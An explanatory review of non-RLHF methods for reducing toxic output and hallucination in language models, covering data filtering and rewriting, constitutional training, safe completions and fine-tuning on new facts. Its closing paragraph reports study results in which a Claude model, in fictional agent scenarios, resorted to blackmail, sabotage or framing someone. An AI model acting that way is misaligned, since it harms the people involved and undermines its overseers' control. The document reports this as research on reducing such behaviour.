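# Reducing toxic output and hallucination in large language models without human-feedback reinforcement learning

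## Toxic text, hallucination and the alternatives to RLHF

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece that is likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models sometimes write abuse, which researchers call toxic text, or state invented things as fact, which researchers call hallucination. The best-known remedy for both faults is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Many other remedies don't use these human ratings. Some change the text a model first learns from, some filter its finished replies, and others intervene at stages in between. Their advocates disagree about which stage is best.

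### How a language model produces text

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes the tokens so far through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer below. The last layer yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

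probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers often restrict which tokens can be drawn. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%. This process doesn't check whether a sentence is true or decent. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a harmless sentence on one run and a slur on the next.

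The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This text amounts to trillions of tokens from the web, much of it fabricated, outdated or biased, according to the hallucination survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than really answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a Senate career and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

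Lambert divides this further training, called post-training, into three methods: imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its output passes an automatic check, such as matching a known answer. RLHF is a form of preference tuning.

### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

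First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them using a set of about 13,000 prompts.

Next came the reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is one lesson. If x is the prompt, y₁ the answer people preferred and y₂ the other, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

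loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's, so the gap between two scores comes to represent the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those it had after the imitation step. Because a reward model only approximates human judgement, language models trained without such a penalty often drift into nonsense that scores well.

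RLHF reduced both hallucination and toxic output but eliminated neither. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, the share of outputs with made-up content fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Any alternative to RLHF has to improve on these results.

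### Why researchers look elsewhere

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model. Paying raters more does not reliably improve their judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters paid by the example have a reason to hurry, and cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

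For hallucination, the more serious problem is that raters mark down expressions of doubt, which encourages a model trained to please them to hide its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used an open reward model to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's") −1.86. In the human comparisons behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Emphatic language was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters were not rewarding emphatic confidence.

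Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the leader of a standard ranking. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged version of the same answer significantly more often than not. When the correct answer was hedged instead, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias considerably by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations, so this is evidence against current reward models rather than against RLHF itself.

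The reward model in RLHF also has to combine many aims into a single score, even when they conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do when a user requests something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they said these were what they really cared about. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Casper and colleagues object that the usual method treats such disagreement as noise, which favors the majority's preferences and disadvantages smaller groups.

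After ChatGPT appeared, many papers offered cheap substitutes for RLHF that relied on imitation alone. According to Lambert, later research repeatedly showed that preference training was hard to do without if a developer wanted the strongest model.

### What counts as an alternative

Casper and colleagues use the term RLHF only for methods that collect human evaluations, fit a reward model to them and then optimise the language model against that reward model. Any method that does not train a reward model on human ratings is therefore an alternative, including filtering the training data or the model's output.

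Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, is a borderline alternative to RLHF. It counts as an alternative because it trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. But the pairs often come from people, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the model will then inherit their bias against hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) evaluates DPO-trained models as implicit reward models.

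AI feedback can keep the whole RLHF procedure, including the reward model, but have another language model compare the outputs instead of people. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) names the source of the preferences as the key distinction between RLHF and AI feedback. By that distinction, AI feedback is also an alternative to RLHF, though some versions mix human and machine labels and only partly qualify.

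In this section, "without RLHF" means that the method used to reduce toxic output or hallucination does not itself involve RLHF. Developers can apply most of these methods to a model already trained with RLHF, and it is then often hard to tell how much of the final behaviour each stage produced.

### Toxicity and how to score it

Toxicity means abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning text, but people use the term loosely. *Toxicity in Online Platforms and AI Systems* (Khapre, Mersha and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen near-synonyms, including misinformation, which would make some hallucinations count as toxic. It also separates explicit toxicity, which is openly aggressive, from implicit toxicity, which uses irony, sarcasm or metaphor and is harder to detect.

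Researchers use automatic classifiers to measure toxicity because nobody can read millions of outputs. The usual one has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion, and it gives each text a score from 0 to 1. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treated the score as a probability and used 0.5 as the threshold for toxic text. They agreed with the tool on 88% of a sample of web documents, but on only 80% of a sample written by GPT-2. Such classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of text by or about minorities.

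Their test set became the standard way to compare remedies. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut them in half. A model receives the first half as its prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. Two measures follow:

- Expected maximum toxicity: the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. It shows how bad the worst output tends to be.
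- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It shows how often the model slips at all.

On harmless prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored almost the same.

These numbers sound worse than they are because a rare event has 25 chances to occur. If a model writes something toxic in 2.6% of its continuations, independently each time, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 48%. The measure suits a company worried that a single toxic output could be shared publicly, but it is less useful for estimating what an ordinary user will see.

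Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw kept updating the classifier. When researchers rescored the same prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and only about 200 the other way. The original set had contained fewer than 22,000 toxic prompts, so nearly half were no longer classified as toxic. A remedy tested with the newer version could look better than an older one for that reason alone. Nobody will be able to rerun the comparison after 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

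### Hallucination and how to score it

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the source given to the model. Being false and being unsupported are different faults.

In the first, the claim conflicts with the world. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a model that named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona. In the second, the claim departs from a text the model was supposed to follow. Asked to summarise a note about a friend named Hill, a model wrote about "Lucas". Such a claim can even be true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, imagine a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that the manuscript was finished in 1797. If the supplied source has no such date, the addition is unsupported whether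 or not it is right. (Zhang and colleagues add a third kind, in which a model contradicts its own earlier words.)

This distinction affects how we interpret results. InstructGPT's fall from 41% to 21% was in unsupported additions to a user's text, so we can infer little from it about how often the model got history wrong.

For claims about the world, a model's willingness to say "I don't know" matters as much as its knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark around this. The model answers difficult factual questions with no access to search, under an instruction that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, and a second model grades the replies. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the incorrect ones, p the partly correct ones and a the abstentions. Then:

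- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

If a model answers 48 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 50, its accuracy is 48%, its hallucination rate is 2 ÷ 52, or about 4%, and its net score is 46. If it instead guesses at the 50 questions it skipped and gets 10 right, its accuracy rises to 58%, which counts as an improvement on an ordinary leaderboard. But it now gives 42 wrong answers and never abstains, so its hallucination rate rises to 100% and its net score falls to 16.

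The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a correct one. A rate of 4% therefore does not mean that 4% of all answers are false (in the example, 2% of replies are). A model can game the rate by refusing every question, which gives it a perfect score of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when Jackson and colleagues ran their test in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, reports all three measures side by side, and a claim to have reduced hallucination needs at least two of them.

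### Where the repair belongs

Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single approach removes hallucination completely and that combining approaches works better. The six positions below are therefore compatible in practice, but their advocates disagree about where to focus most effort.

| Where the repair belongs | What its advocates propose |
|---|---|
| The training data | Remove, rewrite or label bad text before the model learns from it. |
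| Written rules | State in writing how the model should behave, and train it on those rules or on an AI's judgement of how well it follows them. |
| The reward for admitting ignorance | Make "I don't know" score higher than a wrong answer. |
| The model's internals | Find the activations or weights behind a fault and change them. |
| Word choice during generation | Adjust the token probabilities while the model is writing. |
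| Checks outside the model | Supply documents to answer from, check the claims and block bad replies. |

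## The case for changing the training data

Pretraining makes a language model imitate its training text, and web text contains plenty of abuse. Researchers who favour changing the data want to repair the text before the model learns from it, because they think later training only hides what the model learned in pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, sum this up as "alignment is not unlearning". They gave a model pretrained on raw web text the usual safety training, after which it rarely complied with harmful requests. Then they trained it briefly on harmless school mathematics problems, and its compliance rate nearly quadrupled. When they did the same with a model pretrained on repaired text, the mathematics training hardly changed its compliance rate.

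The four main ways to repair the training text are deleting toxic documents, labeling them, rewriting them, and adding new text that explains why they are harmful.

### Deleting toxic documents

A developer can remove toxic text by running a toxicity classifier over every document and pretraining the model only on those that score below a chosen threshold. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tried a variant that required less compute, continuing the pretraining of the finished GPT-2 on non-toxic web pages.

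Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how removing toxic documents from the training data affects a model. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of two public collections of text, and used Perspective API to filter out toxic documents at five thresholds. The more they filtered, the less toxic text the models wrote, but the models also became worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Removing the most toxic 5% of documents lowered question-answering performance by 0.7% on average, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%.

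Longpre and colleagues concede that training on less text may explain this loss. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because performance rose by 1.7% when they removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents instead. Toxic documents in these collections also tended to be better written than the rest. Books, for example, scored high on both quality and profanity, so a toxicity filter removes novels along with abusive text. It also removes some harmless writing in minority dialects.

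### Labelling toxic text

Labelling keeps the toxic text but marks it, so that the model can learn from it without imitating it by default. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, called their version conditional training. It has four steps:

1. Split each training document into sentences and score each sentence with a toxicity classifier.
2. Put a marker meaning "good" before every sentence on the safe side of a threshold, and a marker meaning "bad" before every other sentence.
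3. Pretrain the model on all of the text in the ordinary way, markers included.
4. When the model generates text, start it off with the "good" marker.

The model learns one set of probabilities for text that follows a "good" marker and another for text that follows a "bad" marker, and the last step selects the "good" set. Despite the paper's title, the preferences came from Detoxify, a classifier already trained on online comments, rather than from people comparing the model's answers.

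Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training, which labels the training text, on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The model's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Of the five methods they compared, including deletion, conditional training produced the least toxic text and the text statistically closest to GPT-3's, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. Labelling was much less effective when they introduced it only after pretraining.

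Maini and colleagues applied the idea to a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, with the tags amounting to 5% of each passage's length. During generation, their program keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one, and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

### Adding text that explains the harm

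The warning tags were one part of *Safety Pretraining*. Maini and colleagues also used classifiers to score web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the danger or the history. One original was a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with captions and comment boxes. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent talks about racism.

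Documents with scores of 4 or 5 were too harmful for this treatment. The language model turned them into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. It then turned those conversations into educational articles, which the paper calls moral education.

The researchers added these ingredients one at a time. They also gave every model safety training and then the mathematics training described above, before testing how often it complied with harmful requests.

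| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags, also used during generation | about 8% |

Deleting harmful material on its own made the model less safe than training it on the raw text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But these figures measure compliance with harmful requests, not how much abuse the model writes, so they are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

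In a follow-up from the same group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with deletion. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the new material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The models that never received it, and so saw only safe text, were the least safe straight after pretraining. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% usually worked best. When the program used the warning tags during generation, starting at the beginning worked better.

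The added text did not seem to reduce the models' general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2% when the text was included from the start and 36.1% without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which also adds synthetic text to the pretraining mix, likewise reports only a marginal effect on general ability. Using the tags during generation, however, made the models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

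### Rewriting toxic passages

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the abuse from a text and keep the rest of its meaning. They used two language models to rewrite a collection of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They instructed the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite each text without the toxicity. They further trained the toxic model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the hate speech itself, so it assigned high probabilities to abusive words.

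No separate detector marks the toxic passages. The method finds them token by token, by comparing the two models' probabilities as the base model writes. If δ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, the strength of the correction is:

α = ln(1 + δ) ÷ (1 + ln(1 + δ))

This is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. The program then picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the base model. The number of tokens it picks also grows with α. It lowers the score of each one:

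new logit = base model's logit − α × |toxic model's logit|

All other tokens keep their scores, which is meant to preserve as much of the original meaning as possible. The program generates several versions of each text at different levels of randomness. It scores each version equally on non-toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, and similarity in meaning to the original, then keeps the highest-scoring one.

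Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten texts. They tested the models with prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, and scored the output on the two measures introduced by Gehman and colleagues, with Detoxify as the classifier. The table gives each score before and after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how improbable the output is according to LLaMA2-7B, so higher values suggest less fluent text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

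| Model | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.21 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.77 → 0.21 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.18 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

(The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's improvement in toxicity probability as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best competing methods. The untouched model scored 0.54.)

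The improvement carried over to abuse of disabled people, which the rewritten texts did not cover. On those prompts, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19, and OPT-6.7B's from 0.84 to 0.19. Most of the benefit came from the comparison with the toxic model. When the researchers used only the rewriting instruction, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell only to 0.48.

The quality scores worsened. Perplexity rose for all four models and more than doubled for two. The variety of word pairs in the output fell by roughly half. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the models' writing may become more conservative and formulaic, and they did no systematic human evaluation. They also used Detoxify both to help choose the training texts and to score the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that classifier's errors.

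The experiment also doesn't test the paper's main claim that cleaning the pretraining text prevents a model from learning toxicity. All four models had finished pretraining before they received any rewritten text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, trained two models at each step, and then tried to make each model less toxic.

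They mainly used steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, first on ToxiGen and then on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
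|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

Without correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. With any of the corrections, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it. The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, then shrank.

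The lowest scores exaggerate the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. It raised the 4chan model's prediction error on ordinary web text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model under strong steering and 2.60 for the clean model without steering. Comparing settings that do similar damage is fairer. With weak steering, the 4chan model had an error of 2.65 and toxicity scores of 16.3 and 20.1, while the clean model with medium steering had an error of 2.72 and scores of 28.3 and 20.4. The 4chan model was therefore much less toxic on one test and about equal on the other, with slightly less damage.

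Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents concepts as directions in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other concept *j*

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so removing it would damage them too. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They didn't measure entanglement directly in Olmo-1B, but probes detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from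 those of the clean model.

The findings of Shao and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are compatible because they concern different stages. Shao and colleagues show that cleaned text can correct a model after pretraining, and Li and colleagues show that such corrections can work better if the pretraining data included some toxic text. A developer could therefore include some toxic text in pretraining and correct the model with cleaned text afterward. Neither study supports deleting all toxic text from the pretraining data of a model that will be corrected later, and the work of Longpre, Maini and Sam also counts against doing so. Deletion makes more sense if the model will be released without correction, since the model pretrained on clean text was less toxic in that case. However, the models that these researchers pretrained themselves had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the right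 share of toxic text for a much larger model is still unknown.

### Why cleaner text does less for facts

Cleaning the data helps less with hallucination. A classifier can often detect abuse from the wording alone, but a false statement looks just like a true one. A filter could remove a sentence that names the wrong queen as the mother of Afonso II only if it had the correct answer to check against.

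Models also make errors that appear nowhere in their training text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked one of their partly trained models who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It named Geoffrey Hinton, although the source document correctly listed him as the winner in a different year. A later section explains a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, some hallucination will remain even if the training text contains no errors.

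Adding correct facts to the training data can make a model less reliable. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions and answers drawn from a public database. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size the same.

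The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy on new questions (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer during fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In the most extreme case, the training set contained only unknown facts and the model learned all of them. Its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before training fell to 55.8%.

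Gekhman and colleagues found two simple remedies. One is to stop training early, before the model has learned many of the facts it didn't already know. The other is to remove those facts from the training set. Both remedies protect the model's existing knowledge but teach it little that is new.

### Teaching new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found a way to do both. Their paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three newer open models. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on facts the model already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy showed no similar drop when the training set contained no new facts.

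Their remedy, self-distillation, first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. Training then continues on known and new facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the copy:

loss = ordinary training loss + difference between the model's token probabilities and the copy's

With this penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all of the new ones. A developer who doesn't want to teach new facts can limit the loss by training only the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Both remedies also worked with a standard set of 15,000 instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on that set lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for the attention-only method.

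The same study helps to explain the damage: new facts seem to overwrite old facts about similar things. Kaplan and colleagues were testing a common theory that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. They taught the model the countries of imaginary places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. If a habit of guessing were the cause, both kinds should do similar harm, but a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by 4 points at most. The more a new name's internal representation resembled those of real cities, the more damage it did.

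Other evidence suggests that models apply new facts where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Models also struggle to learn facts that appear only a few times in their training text. Lin and colleagues address this with Active Reading, in which the model takes a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking a fact to related ones. The model then applies each idea to the document and is trained on the resulting text.

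The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 obscure questions. Before this training, the model answered 7% correctly. Repeated training on the original pages raised its score to 16%, paraphrases to 26%, generated questions and answers to 48%, and Active Reading to 66%. That matched the original model's score when it was given the right page with each question. All the generated texts contained most of the answers, so Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the Active Reading material.

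The method is harder to apply to a large body of knowledge. When the researchers added 16 times as many other Wikipedia pages, less than 2% of the encyclopedia, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. They recovered it by making larger adjustments at each training step and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then used those changes to train WikiExpert-8B on a trillion tokens of study material generated from all of Wikipedia. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, was 23.5%, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for Llama 405B, which is about fifty times larger.

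WikiExpert still failed to answer more than three quarters of the questions correctly. The paper reports only accuracy, so it isn't clear how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

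## The case for training on written rules and AI feedback

With RLHF, a developer never has to write down exactly what a good answer is. The reward model learns a standard from thousands of human choices, and nobody can read that standard. Supporters of written rules would rather state the standard in words and have a language model apply it, both by correcting its own answers and by comparing pairs of answers in place of human raters. Anyone can then read the rules, and the developer can change one without collecting new ratings.

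### Constitutional AI

The best-known version comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote roughly ten principles in plain English and used them to train models of up to 52 billion parameters, with no human labels for harmfulness. The first phase works like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful output.
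2. The program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. The program repeats the last two steps with other principles.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the final versions.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The model then critiques its answer, noting that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites the answer to advise against it. Bai and colleagues found that repeated revision made answers progressively less harmful, and that asking for a critique before the revision worked better than asking for the revision alone.

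The second phase is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model uses a principle to pick the better one. Those choices train the reward model.

Crowdworkers judged this model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. Some of that lead may come from the crowdworkers' instructions, though. They were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and Constitutional AI was designed to make models less evasive. The people whose labels trained the older model had rewarded evasive answers. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels for harm, and weaker evidence that they are better. "Harm" here also includes helping with crimes, so the result isn't a measure of toxicity alone.

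Bai and colleagues' method still relied on human preferences. They started from a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful, and in the second phase they mixed the AI's labels for harm with human labels for helpfulness. But the AI that labels responses may not need training on human ratings. On 438 test comparisons, pretrained models that reasoned step by step performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

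Someone also has to write the rules, and who that should be is unsettled. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they want a wider group to redraft them. They argue that every developer chooses some principles, and that a short list is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of ratings. RLHF has the same problem, since somebody writes the instructions that the raters follow.

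### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, meaning that they write out a chain of thought before answering. The method teaches a model to think about written safety policies before it replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the procedure. OpenAI sorts safety-related prompts into categories, such as privacy or erotic content, and has a written policy for each. It attaches the relevant policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it. A second model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.

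Next, the program removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the bare prompt, followed by the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning still refers to the policy, the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it unaided. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying when it should.

That last step makes the model's response depend heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 twice for the same details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It supplied the full calculation when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the request was blunter.

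### Grading the reply instead of the request

OpenAI's next method, safe completions, went into GPT-5 in August 2025. It keeps the written policies but judges what the model wrote rather than what the user seemed to want. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets two scores between 0 and 1:

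reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply's safety score is 1 if it fully complies with the policy, 0 if it seriously violates it, and somewhere in between if it is borderline. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative.

Suppose a user wants a speech mocking a colleague's religion. Using invented scores, an abusive speech might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.2. An offer to tease the colleague about their bad parking instead might get 0.7 and 1, giving a reward of 0.7. In RLHF, this trade-off often depends on what the raters happened to prefer, whereas here the developer sets it in a formula.

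Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a less controlled test because those models differ in many other ways. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe when the request was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. Across the experiments, models trained this way were more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe.

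More than half of the prompts concerned wrongdoing such as hacking, and hate speech was only one of several other topics, so the overall result is weak evidence about abusive text. A model trained to satisfy one AI grader may also satisfy another for the wrong reasons. OpenAI had human reviewers assess replies as well, which partly addresses this concern. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a different approach to the same goal. It keeps the refusal but adjusts the model's activations to add an explanation and a constructive alternative.

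### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

By May 2026 Anthropic had moved well beyond critique and revision. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of Claude's training: synthetic documents based on its constitution, example replies that follow it, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. The paper also mentions a preference model that Anthropic uses for RLHF, so Claude's training does include human feedback.

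Experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 support explaining the rules rather than only showing good behaviour. In fictional scenarios where an AI agent could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

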